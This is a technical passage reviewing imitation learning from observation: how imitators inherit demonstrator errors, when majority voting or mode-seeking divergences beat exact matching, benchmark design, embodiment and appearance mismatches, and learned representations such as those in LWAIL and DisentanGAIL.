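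An error bound can easily hide the demonstrator's own loss. Xu and colleagues study how cloning errors grow with the length of a task, using an example in which the demonstrator chooses once between a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever and a state that gives −1. The demonstrator picks the good state 90% of the time, and the clone picks it 85% of the time. At $\gamma=0.99$ the demonstrator's return is 79.2 and the clone's is 69.3, and the analysis is about the difference of 9.9. An agent that always chose the good state would have a return of 99, so the demonstrator's own loss is 19.8, twice the loss that cloning adds.

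Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe the result as a performance ceiling that remains even with perfect imitation. In their survey, Burnwal and colleagues likewise say that a learner with a single demonstrator needs optimal demonstrations to behave optimally. The inherited faults can be ordinary. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) mentions demonstrators who overshoot turns, hesitate or move jerkily because their controls are too coarse. A robot that imitates them perfectly will do the same, even if its own controls are fine enough to avoid it.

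This ceiling comes from exact matching, though, and some learners do outperform their demonstrators. Most of the evidence on when this happens comes from learners designed to depart from the recorded frequencies.

### When the commonest choice is better than a match

The simplest departure is to take whichever route the demonstrator took more often, every time. In the corridor example the outcome depends on which side of one half the demonstrator's habit falls:

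| Demonstrator takes the short route | Return of an exact match | Return of always taking the commoner route |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 6.8 | 6 |
| 40% of the time | 7.6 | 6 |
| 60% of the time | 8.4 | 10 |
| 90% of the time | 9.6 | 10 |

A person who knows that the short route is better but sometimes takes a wrong turn is in one of the two lower rows, and the rule removes all of their mistakes. The over-cautious person is in the top row, where the rule removes the only good trips. More data makes both outcomes more certain. If 101 people each pick the short route independently with probability 0.6, the majority picks it about 98% of the time, but if the probability is 0.2, it practically never does.

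Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that a model trained on the output of several experts can't beat the best of them if it reproduces their pooled choices exactly and every expert contributes equally in every situation. Its expected reward is then the average of theirs. The model can do better if it samples at a low *temperature*, which shifts probability towards its most likely outputs. Near temperature zero, it almost always produces the most likely one, which amounts to a majority vote among the experts.

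They also prove that choosing the most common move is enough to beat a single expert who makes random mistakes, however frequent. Suppose a player has 20 legal moves, one of them best, and picks a move at random 90% of the time and the best move otherwise. The best move still comes up 14.5% of the time and each of the others 4.5%, so with enough data the most common move is the best one.

In their main experiment, they trained chess models on human games from the website Lichess, leaving out players above a certain rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass those players.

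Zhang and colleagues suspect that weaker players' mistakes are more varied. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player with added noise, but a 1500 player doesn't play like a 2000 player with added noise. In common positions, moves were less varied in the data with the higher rating cut-off. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't confirm it, because they could measure variety only in positions that occurred more than 100 times, which left out most of the middle game.

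The gain was also concentrated in certain positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some. This is expected if most players handle most positions adequately and different players blunder in different positions.

The mistakes must be independent of one another. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated experts who wrote about a fictional world. Each expert knew a fixed share of the facts and held independently drawn false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, a model that always gave its most likely answer was right more than 80% of the time. When it sampled at the ordinary temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the individual experts.

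Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so a majority vote is unreliable. The same applies to physical skills. If people generally underestimate inertia, as Reddy and colleagues observe, recording a thousand drivers instead of one will not remove the error.

A group can also outperform its members without any voting if people contribute most where they are most skilled. Suppose there are two junctions, each with a short route that returns 10 and a long one that returns 6. Ann takes the short route only at the first junction, and Bo only at the second, so each earns 8 on average. If each supplies 90% of the recordings at the junction they know well, the short route makes up 90% of the pooled recordings at both, and an imitator that matches the pool earns 9.6. This is consistent with the return bound because the demonstrator is now the pool, which is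 better than either person. For two experts, Abreu and colleagues derive the condition that the one who does better in a situation must, on average, also supply more of the data there. If the most confused people record the most attempts, pooling has the opposite effect.

### Limits of voting in control tasks

The chess models and the fictional experts are useful evidence about noise, but they differ from a robot that learns from observation. The chess records include the moves, whereas the robot's demonstrations don't include actions. The theory also assumes that experts have covered every situation, but after about move 15 nearly every chess position is new. Zhang and colleagues argue that the network handles new positions by representing similar positions similarly. A robot with continuous positions has the same problem from its first step, since two recordings almost never pass through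 the same state.

Choosing the demonstrator's most common action separately in each state can also break a sequence of actions. Suppose a demonstrator hesitates at a doorway, staying put with probability 0.6 at each step and otherwise walking through. An imitator that matches these probabilities exactly waits 1.5 steps on average before going through. One that always takes the most common action stays at the door forever, unless its state includes how long it has been waiting.

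Averaging positions can be worse than voting. If half the recordings pass a cup on the left and half on the right, the average path goes through the cup.

*Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a milder remedy for behavioural cloning's tendency to overfit noisy recordings. Training several clones and combining their outputs makes the result less sensitive to noise. This should help with errors that differ from clone to clone, but clones that all learn from the same over-cautious person will all learn that person's caution.

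Some imitators beat their demonstrators by a wide margin for reasons that have little to do with filtering noise. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) tests ILDE, an imitator with added exploration, on the Atari game BeamRider. The expert scored about 1,900 points. ILDE scored about 11,500 without added noise, six times the expert's score, and about 10,700 when random actions replaced half of the chosen ones. Since ILDE had this lead without any injected errors, removing such errors can't explain it. The errors were also random, so the result doesn't show what happens when a demonstrator errs consistently in one direction.

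### Covering both routes or settling on one

The choice of divergence can have the same effect as a vote, but only when the imitator can't reproduce the whole distribution. If the imitator can match the demonstrator exactly, every divergence from the previous section reaches its minimum at the same place, and the robot in the corridor example earns 6.8 whichever divergence the engineer picks.

Suppose the robot has to commit to one corridor, because its policy allows no randomness. The KL divergence as the previous section used it, $D_{KL}(d^\pi\,\|\,d^E)$, averages over the imitator's own visits. It penalises going where the demonstrator rarely goes, and gives no separate penalty for leaving out something the demonstrator does. Measured over the choice of route, with the over-cautious demonstrator, it is

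- $\log(1/0.8)\approx0.22$ if the robot always takes the long route, and
- $\log(1/0.2)\approx1.61$ if it always takes the short one.

The robot settles on the long route and earns 6. If the demonstrator had taken the short route 60% of the time, the values would be 0.92 for the long route and 0.51 for the short one, so the robot would settle on the short route and earn 10. These are the same choices a majority vote would make, and they make a bias worse in the same way. Researchers call a divergence with this tendency *mode-seeking* (a mode is a peak in the distribution).

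Reversing the order gives $D_{KL}(d^E\,\|\,d^\pi)$, which averages over the demonstrator's visits. This form is called *mode-covering* because it is infinite if the imitator never does something that the demonstrator does, however rarely. The imitator therefore has to use both corridors. A flexible policy will keep a little probability on everything in the recordings, including slips. Behavioural cloning minimises a divergence of this kind between action choices, which helps explain why clones retain rare mistakes. A policy that can produce only a single bell-shaped spread of positions may cover both routes by centring the spread between them, where there may be a wall.

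Xu and colleagues derive the same bound on the difference in return from both directions of the KL divergence, so the bound doesn't help engineers choose between them. A mode-seeking divergence is a reasonable choice when the demonstrator is usually right and the policy can't represent every variation. With a biased demonstrator, it can produce a policy that always makes a mistake the demonstrator made often. Engineers can't tell from the divergence alone which case applies.

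### Demonstrators in the benchmarks

Most published tests measure the matching error using a demonstrator whose own gap is close to zero. In the benchmark that Sikchi and colleagues used for DILO, "suboptimal" refers only to the offline data. The demonstration to imitate comes from a separate "expert" dataset, produced by a trained policy. A high score is therefore little evidence of how DILO would cope with a bad demonstration.

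The DILO experiments with Robomimic, a collection of recorded manipulation tasks, divide recordings of people in the same way. The 50 demonstrations come from the "Proficient-Human" part of the collection. The offline data come from a wider mix of people and are usually of lower quality, with no trajectories from the proficient group added. Using measured object positions, DILO lifted a cube in 97% of attempts and SMODICE in 46%. On a harder task with a can, DILO succeeded in 64% of attempts and SMODICE in 28%. Using camera images, DILO succeeded in 94% of attempts with the cube but only 15% with the can.

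This test is stricter than the walking benchmark because the offline data contains few of the actions a skilled operator would take. It still tests whether the robot can follow a skilled person. The less skilled people supplied experience for the robot to learn from, but the robot never had to imitate them.

The real puck-hitting task came closest to testing human error, since people often need several tries to hit the moving puck. But Sikchi and colleagues removed the mistakes from the demonstrations, so DILO's nine successes in ten trials don't show how it would have handled the unedited recordings.

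Even tests that use poor demonstrators often use artificial ones. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, set out to surpass suboptimal demonstrators. They tested their ranking method, which a later section explains, with demonstrations from reinforcement-learning agents whose training had stopped early. Beating these agents is a real result, but their faults come from unfinished training, not from habits carried over from another task, mistaken beliefs about ice or a joystick that controls two axes at a time.

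The way papers report scores can also hide how far the demonstrator is from optimal. Rafailov and colleagues judge their method by whether it reaches the demonstrator's level, which it does on most of their tasks. This is a fair measure of imitation, but the delivery robot would get a perfect score on it for matching its demonstrator, even though it earns 6.8 out of a possible 10.

A better test would report the demonstrator's return, the imitator's return and the best known return for each task. It would also vary the demonstrator's bias while holding the offline data fixed. Robomimic already includes recordings from less skilled people, which could serve as the demonstrations. To control the bias, a researcher could program a simulated demonstrator to take the long corridor 20%, 50% and then 80% of the time, and check whether the imitator's return falls from 9.2 to 8 and then to 6.8.

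## When raw observations are not comparable

The return bound and the corridor examples assume that the demonstrator and the imitator record the same kind of state and can make the same moves. If either assumption is false, matching can fail even with a perfect demonstrator.

### When appearance gives the imitator away

Burnwal and colleagues distinguish first-person recordings, in which the demonstrator and the learner observe the world in the same form, from third-person recordings, which show the demonstrator from a different viewpoint. For a robot with a fixed camera, footage from a head-mounted camera counts as third-person. When the wearer's head turns, every object in the picture shifts, so the difference between two consecutive frames reflects both head movement and progress in the task.

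Suppose a robot learns to put away cups from videos of people doing it. Every demonstration image contains a hand and every robot image contains a gripper, so the discriminator can classify every image correctly from that difference alone. In GAIfO it would output 1 for everything the robot does, so the reward $-\log D$ would be 0 whether the robot shelved the cup or dropped it. The Jensen–Shannon divergence would equal $\log 2$, its maximum, for every policy.

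Weaker cues also interfere with learning. In the earlier GAIfO example, the reward was 1.10 for a move that the imitator made half as often as the demonstrator, and 0.41 for a move that it made twice as often. Now suppose the robot's lighting is 99 times as common in its own images as in the demonstrations. The ideal discriminator's outputs rise to about 0.980 and 0.995, and the rewards fall to about 0.020 and 0.005. The difference between the two rewards, which is what the policy learns from, shrinks from 0.69 to 0.015.

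In theory, a reward equal to the log-ratio of the two frequencies would avoid this, because the lighting would only add the same constant to every move. But if a discriminator can already classify images by their lighting, learning about cups would barely improve its accuracy. *Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints* (Cetin and Celiktutan, 2021) used a log-ratio reward, and the problem remained. On a scale from 0 for random behaviour to 1 for the demonstrator's level, an imitator whose discriminator had no protection against such cues scored 0.99 on a simulated reaching task when the two agents looked and moved alike. It scored 0.29 with a different body, 0.20 with a different appearance, and 0.19 with both. The policy acted on the arm's own state, not on the images, so the drop in the appearance test must have come from the reward.

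The discriminator can rely on a cue much less obvious than a change of colour. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated arm to lift a block, using 100 demonstrations by people operating the same arm. Their adversarial imitator, whose discriminator saw images but no actions, scored about 165 out of 200. When they added two blocks irrelevant to the task, its score fell to about 30. The discriminator had memorised where the blocks lay at the start of all 100 demonstrations and classified other arrangements as the imitator's, even in 25 new human demonstrations. The imitator did much better when its training episodes started from the memorised arrangements. Training the discriminator to ignore such cues, as described in the next section, raised the score to about 180 without controlling the starting arrangements.

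Żołna and colleagues also explain why the problem can grow during training. At first, the discriminator can identify the imitator by its clumsy behaviour. As the imitator improves, its behaviour becomes more like the demonstrator's, and the discriminator has to rely on other differences.

If the imitator can influence the cue, the reward may be misleading as well as weak. According to *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023), such cues can draw a policy towards states that aren't meaningful behaviour. For example, a robot whose gripper never appears in the demonstrations might earn a high reward by keeping its arm out of the camera's view.

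DILO doesn't use a discriminator, but it can also fail when the demonstrations look different from the robot's own data. If no demonstration image resembles anything in the robot's old data, nothing links the two sets, and the ideal $V$ is nearly constant over the robot's own moves. Every old action then gets about the same weight, so the robot clones its old data.

Sikchi and colleagues avoided this problem in the strawberry task by representing the hand and the gripper as points. DILO then succeeded in at least 22 of 30 trials with each kind of demonstration, whether people had steered the arm or carried the strawberry by hand. The reduction works because this task depends almost entirely on position, but it would discard the grip and wrist angle needed to turn a key.

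### Moves the imitator cannot make

Two agents whose observations have the same form may still be unable to make the same moves. This happens even between robots of the same make, and Burnwal and colleagues mention mechanical faults, a low battery, a different floor surface and a heavier load as possible causes.

*Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* (Gangwani, Zhou and Peng, 2022) illustrates the problem with a grid. The demonstrator moves diagonally between opposite corners, but the imitator can move only horizontally and vertically. On a five-by-five grid, the demonstrator visits five cells. A sensible imitator takes a staircase path through nine cells, including those five. A poor one follows the edge of the grid, also through nine cells, and shares only the two corners with the demonstrator.

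Neither imitator makes diagonal moves, so the total variation distance between each imitator's state pairs and the demonstrator's is 1, and a discriminator can perfectly separate both from the demonstrator. Comparing only the cells, without discounting, gives a distance of 4/9 for the staircase and 7/9 for the edge, so state matching ranks the staircase, the better path, higher.

This is a reason to match states when the demonstrator's and robot's bodies differ, but matching states loses information about direction. For example, the two arms circling a table in opposite directions visit the same states equally often. Including velocity in the state recovers the direction, but a slow robot then can't reach a fast demonstrator's states.

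Because of discounting, state frequencies depend on speed even when the state doesn't include velocity. In the first section's example, taking twice as long to reach the bowl cut the arm's visitation there from 35% to 12%. A robot that moves at half the demonstrator's speed can follow the same path exactly and still fail to match the demonstrator's state frequencies.

Gangwani and colleagues compared the two choices on five simulated walking robots. They gave the imitator twice the demonstrator's mass, half its gravity, or twice its joint friction, for a total of 15 cases. GAIfO matched pairs, and VAIL matched states. The scores below are shares of the return the demonstrator earned in its own body. In the last column, the agent learned from the true reward in the imitator's body.

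| Imitator's body | GAIfO (pairs) | VAIL (states) | AILO | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah, double mass | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Half-Cheetah, half gravity | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Walker, double mass | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Humanoid, double friction | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Ant, half gravity | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.75 |

Across all 15 cases, VAIL beat GAIfO in eight, lost in six and tied in one, averaging about 0.47 to GAIfO's 0.42. This is weak support for matching states, especially since some of the difference could come from VAIL's limit on how much information its discriminator can use.

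AILO, a method from Gangwani and colleagues, trains a second policy, the advisor, in the imitator's body. At each state the demonstrator visited, the advisor learns to choose the action whose result is closest to the demonstrator's next move. The obvious measure of closeness, the log-probability of the resulting move under the demonstrator, is minus infinity for every advisor if the imitator's body can't reproduce any of the demonstrated moves.

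AILO therefore trains one network to copy the outputs of a fixed, random network on the demonstrator's moves. The copy gets less accurate further from those moves, so its error gives a graded measure of distance from them. The imitator then matches the advisor's states and actions, which the imitator's own body can produce. It also learns to return to the demonstrated states after straying. The advisor alone never learns this, and it scored only 0.19 on the double-mass Half-Cheetah.

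AILO averaged about 0.56 over the 15 cases, compared with 0.78 for learning from the true reward. The true-reward scores in the last column of the table help in interpreting the others. A score of 0.57 on the double-mass Half-Cheetah is better than it looks, because learning from the true reward reached only 0.67 in the same body. On the Ant with half gravity, every imitation method failed even though the body was clearly capable of walking well.

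### Leaving out what the robot cannot do

Another remedy keeps the pairs but reduces the influence of those that the robot can't reproduce. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* does this with EF-GAIfO, which judges feasibility from what the robot has already done. During training, a network learns to compress and reconstruct the robot's own moves. It reconstructs familiar moves well and unfamiliar ones badly. Each demonstrated move with reconstruction error $e$ then gets the weight

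$$f=\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{e_{\text{high}}-e}{e_{\text{high}}-e_{\text{low}}},\,0,\,1\right),$$

which is 1 for errors below $e_{\text{low}}$ and 0 for errors above $e_{\text{high}}$. The discriminator counts each demonstrated move $f$ times. In effect, the imitator no longer matches $d^E$ but an edited version, $f\,d^E$, with the strange moves faded out.

In the simplest test, a point had to travel eight metres. Ten demonstrations stayed within its speed limit, and ten others followed nearly the same path too fast. EF-GAIfO reached the goal in 90% of trials and GAIfO in 15%. In a second test, which mixed five paths of which only two were feasible, EF-GAIfO succeeded in 100% of trials and GAIfO in 50%. The simulation ended an episode as soon as the point exceeded its limit, so copying a fast demonstration always failed. The infeasible demonstrations would probably have done less harm to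 a robot that merely lagged behind them.

The harder test used a four-legged robot with a gripper, which had to walk to an object and pick it up. People recorded 30 demonstrations with a hand-held device and deliberately included fast reaches and steep tilts. On the real robot, EF-GAIfO succeeded in 30 of 40 trials. GAIfO succeeded in six, as did an adapted version of an earlier method that learns to give less weight to poor demonstrations.

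This approach can mistake moves the robot hasn't tried yet for impossible ones. In the speed test, the feasible demonstrations had an average weight of only 0.14 after 100 rounds of training, and didn't reach 0.92 until round 3,000. The infeasible ones ended at 0.14. EF-GAIfO loosens its thresholds as training goes on, which helps, but a necessary move that the robot never happens to try could keep a low weight. The weights also depend only on the robot's movement, so they can't account for a step being possible on a flat floor but impossible on rubble.

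If every demonstration is infeasible for the robot, weighting has no good ones to select, and it makes more sense to change the demonstrations. Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026), in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, asked 15 people to demonstrate tasks with a hand-held gripper. Learned models of the robot estimated whether it could follow each motion. The handle vibrated when the robot probably couldn't, and a screen showed the problem spots afterwards.

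One task was to move a thin peg from one vial to another around an obstacle. Policies trained by BCO on recordings made without feedback failed in all 150 trials. The success rate was 90% when demonstrators received both kinds of feedback and infeasible moves were removed before training. All demonstrators recorded without feedback first, so practice may explain part of the improvement, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

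### Offline data that miss the demonstrator's states

Matching can also fail when the robot shares the demonstrator's body and camera but learns only from old data. Methods such as SMODICE compare the offline distribution $\rho$ with $d^E$. If the old data contains none of the states the demonstrator visited, a discriminator can separate the two datasets perfectly, as it can with the hand and the gripper, and its reward doesn't distinguish the better old actions from the worse ones.

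DILO's mixtures keep the divergence finite, but they don't supply moves missing from the offline data. Suppose the demonstrator spends 20% of its time on such a move. With $\beta=0.5$, the demonstrator's mixture gives this move a share of 0.1, and the mixture of any policy restricted to the offline data gives it 0. The chi-square divergence then includes a term of $0.1\times(0-1)^2=0.1$ whatever the policy does, and a fixed penalty can't guide learning.

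A distance-based divergence can still rank policies in this situation because it measures how far each policy is from the demonstrator. But the underlying distance must be meaningful, and the straight-line distance between raw observations often isn't.

In practice, thin coverage can be nearly as harmful as none. In the benchmark by Sikchi and colleagues, SMODICE scored 85.2 on HalfCheetah and DILO 91.2 when the random offline data included 200 good trajectories. With 30, SMODICE scored 4.1 and DILO 52.3. Thirty trajectories of 1,000 steps still contain many examples of running, but they make up about 3% of the data instead of 17%. The drop varies by task. On Walker2d, neither method lost more than about a point.

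GAIfO runs new policies on the robot, so it can overcome the problem by exploring. But the comparison becomes informative only after the robot reaches the demonstrator's states, which may take a long time for a difficult skill.

### The same scene as numbers and as images

The Robomimic experiments removed most of these differences because the demonstrations and the offline data came from the same kind of simulated arm, observed the same way. The table gives the success rates that Sikchi and colleagues measured from states and from images, including results with machine-generated offline data.

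| Task and offline data | SMODICE, states | SMODICE, images | DILO, states | DILO, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, people | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Can, people | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| Lift, machine | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Can, machine | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

BCO failed completely in all eight settings. With human offline data, DILO scored 3 percentage points lower from images than from states on Lift, and 49 points lower on Can. The number of dimensions alone can't explain why the drop was so much larger on Can, because the images in both tasks have the same number of pixels. With machine-generated data, DILO even did better on Lift from images than from states.

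The tasks differ in how much the scene varies. In Lift, the cube starts in a small square at the centre of the table. In Can, the can may start anywhere in a bin. The state version also includes the object's position relative to the gripper, while in the image version the network must infer it from the images. This inference was plausibly manageable for a cube whose starting position barely changes and too hard for the can, but the experiment didn't vary the starting area separately, so this remains a guess.

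The results also don't show whether the failure came from $V$ or the policy. The policy acted on images too, so it may have chosen badly even where $V$ ranked the moves correctly. Giving the policy measured positions and $V$ the images, or the reverse, would help separate these explanations. The experiment didn't include a different viewpoint or body, so it can't show how DILO would perform with either. It does show that identical cameras and bodies aren't enough to make image matching work.

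### A slow body or a hesitant person

A mismatch between demonstrator and imitator can look the same in a recording as demonstrator error. Suppose a recording shows an arm taking twenty steps to reach the bowl, and the imitator could do it in ten. The demonstrator's arm may have been slower, in which case the route is still good evidence of how to do the task and only the pace needs to change. But the demonstrator may also have been unsure of the way, and then the route is suspect too.

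A feasibility check can't settle this. It detects moves that are too fast for the robot, but a fast robot can reproduce every slow move, so the demonstrator's hesitation gets full weight. The check can also discard a quick, skilful motion along with a careless jerk, because the robot can do neither.

Speed is also a poor sign of skill. In a circle-tracing task, the participants in the study by Takahashi and colleagues often moved faster than the robot could. With feedback, they stayed within its speed limit. Someone comparing the two sets of recordings might think less confident people had made the slower ones, when the same people had made both and had only adapted to the robot.

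A detailed recording sometimes shows whether a demonstration was slow because of the arm or because of the person. A slow arm makes many small moves, while a hesitant person with a fast arm alternates between stopping and moving at full speed. Pairs of consecutive positions show this difference, but state frequencies can hide it, so an engineer who switches to state matching because the bodies differ may no longer see it. A cautious person who moves a fast arm slowly throughout, however, produces the same recording as someone driving a slow arm at its limit. To tell these two apart, the engineer needs information from outside the recording, such as the arm's top speed.

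## Matching in a learned representation

DILO compares raw observations, and Sikchi and colleagues hoped that matching in a "compact representation space" would one day remove this limit. The matching itself would stay the same, and only the things it compares would change. A representation $\phi$ is a learned function that turns an observation $s$ into a shorter list of numbers. The imitator then matches pairs of these lists instead of pairs of observations:

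$$\min_\pi\ D\Big(d^\pi\big(\phi(s),\phi(s')\big)\,\Big\|\,d^E\big(\phi(s),\phi(s')\big)\Big).$$

In the strawberry task, the researchers built such a function by hand when they reduced the hand and the gripper to points. Learning $\phi$ from data could extend the idea to tasks where nobody knows how to write the reduction down. Some researchers use $\phi$ to give the distance between two states a better meaning, and others use it to remove differences in appearance from video. (A representation can also select a whole policy, as the next section explains, but here $\phi$ describes a single moment.)

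### Distance around a wall

Suppose a demonstrator waits at a door. One imitator stops a metre short of it and another stops five metres short. The total variation distance is 1 for both, because neither imitator is ever where the demonstrator is. The *Wasserstein distance* tells them apart. It treats the two distributions as piles of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it travels. Here it equals 1 for the first imitator and 5 for the second. In general,

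$$W_1(p,q)=\min_{\Pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\Pi}\big[c(x,y)\big],$$

where $\Pi$ is a plan for moving the earth from $p$ to $q$, and $c(x,y)$ is the distance from $x$ to $y$.

Someone has to choose $c$. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, point out that many imitation methods use straight-line distance without discussing it. The choice comes from the way they compute $W_1$. Finding the best plan directly is hard, so they use an equivalent form:

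$$W_1(d^\pi,d^E)=\max_{f}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,s')\sim d^\pi}\big[f(s,s')\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,s')\sim d^E}\big[f(s,s')\big],$$

where the value of $f$ may not differ between two points by more than the distance between them. The function $f$ works as a discriminator, and $-f$ is the imitator's reward. To enforce the limit, training penalises $f$ wherever its slope is too steep, and a slope measures change per unit of straight-line distance.

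This is a problem around walls. Suppose a demonstrator stands right behind a thin wall, and a robot on the other side is 0.2 metres away but has to walk 12 metres to reach the demonstrator. A second robot, 3 metres down an open corridor, can walk straight there. The first robot is much closer in straight-line distance, even though it has farther to walk. Since $f$ can change by only 0.2 across the wall, positions on the two sides earn nearly the same reward.

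### Learning which states are close

LWAIL, the method from Yang and colleagues, replaces positions with a $\phi$ that reflects how long it takes to get from one state to another. It learns $\phi$ with an earlier technique, the intention-conditioned value function, which estimates

$$V(s,s_+,z)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}(s_t=s_+)\ \Big|\ s_0=s,\ \text{heading for } z\Big].$$

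This is the discounted number of visits to $s_+$ by an agent that starts in $s$ and heads for the goal $z$ as directly as it can. The network has to express this value as a product,

$$V(s,s_+,z)=\phi(s)^{\top}\,T(z)\,\psi(s_+),$$

so everything it knows about the starting state has to be in $\phi(s)$.

In the wall example, suppose $\gamma=0.99$, each step covers 0.2 metres, and the agent passes the demonstrator's spot once on its way to $z$. The value is 1 if the agent starts on that spot, about 0.86 if it starts in the corridor, 15 steps away, and about 0.55 if it starts behind the wall, 60 steps away. The goal and $s_+$ are the same in all three cases, so only $\phi(s)$ can produce the difference. The two sides of the wall therefore get different representations, even though their positions are almost identical.

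This stage uses 10,000 pairs of consecutive states from a robot acting at random, 1% as much experience as it later collects while imitating. The robot has no goal, so the learning algorithm picks goals afterward. It gives moves that turn out better than expected for reaching the goal nine times the weight of the others, and it needs neither actions nor rewards. *Offline Imitation Learning upon Arbitrary Demonstrations by Pre-Training Dynamics Representations* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2025) also pretrains on data of any quality, and a real four-legged robot learned to walk with this method from 1,000 seconds of demonstrations. But the method's representation describes states together with actions, so the demonstrations must include actions.

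After pretraining, LWAIL freezes $\phi$ and runs a loop much like GAIfO's. The discriminator $f$ now receives the pairs $(\phi(s),\phi(s'))$, and the reward is $\sigma(-f(\phi(s),\phi(s')))$, where $\sigma$ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1.

Yang and colleagues write that, with unlimited data and perfect training, matching the pairs would recover the same paths with any distance. In LWAIL, $\phi$ makes the match easier to find and isn't meant to change which behaviour counts as a match.

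### What the representation added

Yang and colleagues tested LWAIL on four simulated walking robots, with one demonstrator trajectory each. The scores use the D4RL scale.

| | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Ant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 113.2 | 88.4 | 106.8 | 117.0 | 106.4 |
| LWAIL | 108.8 | 90.4 | 106.5 | 90.5 | 99.07 |
| LWAIL without $\phi$ | 108.3 | 86.0 | 62.4 | 40.7 | 74.36 |

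Nearly all of the gain came from Walker2d and Ant. On the other two robots, straight-line distance was already good enough. Two other learned representations, which don't use goals, each averaged about 87 in the same algorithm. So roughly half of the improvement came from using a reasonable learned representation, and the rest from using this particular one.

The learned representation $\phi$ doesn't transfer easily to other methods. WDAIL, an older Wasserstein method that also receives the demonstrator's actions, averaged 89.9 on its own and 53.0 with the same $\phi$ added. LWAIL fell to between 25 and 29 when Yang and colleagues swapped its reinforcement-learning algorithm for either of two common alternatives. They read these results as evidence that $\phi$ suits their combination best, which seems right. An engineer who adds $\phi$ to a different matching method therefore can't count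 on the same gain.

The mazes test the wall argument more directly. A ball has to roll to a target, and the researchers moved its starting state away from the demonstrated one by random amounts.

| Maze | Spread of starting states | LWAIL | Without $\phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0 | 144.6 | 117.9 |
| Medium | 0.2 | 143.4 | −17.0 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 135.1 | −17.0 |
| Large | 0 | 156.7 | 148.3 |
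| Large | 0.2 | 157.0 | −11.1 |
| Large | 0.5 | 157.1 | −11.1 |

Without $\phi$, the imitator did well only when it started where the demonstrator did. When the starting point changed slightly, it scored below a random policy, and its results hardly varied between runs, so it probably got stuck in the same way each time. With $\phi$, it found its way back to the demonstrated path. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that reachability is what matters, because two points on opposite sides of a wall can be close in a straight line but far apart by any path the imitator can take.

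A harder maze task replaces the ball with a four-legged robot. LWAIL scored 34.8 there and 0.03 without $\phi$, but SMODICE, which uses no learned distance, scored 44.4. Both methods' scores varied by about 7 points between runs, so SMODICE's lead is uncertain. Still, a method can evidently do well in this maze without a reachability representation. Yang and colleagues note that SMODICE's settings differ between environments, while LWAIL's stay fixed.

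They also offer a theorem in support of $\phi$. It assumes a nearly deterministic world and an agent heading for a goal. The agent's visitation of a move is then approximately a weighted sum of the numbers in $\phi(s)$:

$$d(s,s')\approx\eta^{\top}\phi(s).$$

Near-determinism matters because the proof assumes that an agent that can step directly to the next state on its path will do so, and will almost never miss it and come back later. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem, which is weaker than it looks because the weights $\eta$ in the proof change from one move to the next.

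To test the assumption, Yang and colleagues added random noise to the actions, which range from −1 to 1. LWAIL's average fell from 95.8 without noise to 94.3 with a noise level of 0.1, 92.3 with 0.2, and 46.2 with 0.5. (The noiseless figure differs from 99.07 because it comes from a separate set of runs.) They conclude that the method is robust, which is fair for mild noise, but at the highest level the Ant scored −12.9, below a random policy. Noise that strong would trouble any controller, and the test includes neither LWAIL without $\phi$ nor an agent with the true reward, so we can't tell whether $\phi$ failed or the task became too hard.

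LWAIL did badly when the demonstrator's body differed from the imitator's. With a demonstrator whose torso was half as long, it scored 24.3 on HalfCheetah, compared with 90 when the bodies matched. SMODICE scored 23.2 with the same mismatch. LWAIL learns $\phi$ from the imitator's own movements, so $\phi$ describes what the imitator's body can reach and doesn't map a differently built demonstrator's positions to the imitator's. Yang and colleagues didn't test LWAIL on images and leave that to future work.

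### Removing appearance from video

In video, $\phi$ has to discard the cues that identify the imitator, such as a gripper where the demonstrations show a hand. Cetin and Celiktutan built a discriminator, DisentanGAIL, that reduces each image to $\phi$ and then classifies the behaviour from four consecutive representations. They limit the *mutual information* between $\phi$ and the source of the image, which is the number of bits of information that one provides about the other. When each agent supplies half the images, the mutual information is 1 bit if $\phi$ fully identifies the source.

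A limit of zero, under which $\phi$ reveals nothing about who is in the picture, is too strict, as Cetin and Celiktutan show with a toy example. Each image shows which agent acted and whether it was at the target. The agent is at the target in 8 of the demonstrator's 12 images and 2 of the imitator's 12, so an image of an agent at the target has an 80% chance of coming from the demonstrator. If $\phi$ may reveal nothing about the source, it can't record whether the agent is at the target, and the imitator has nothing left to learn from.

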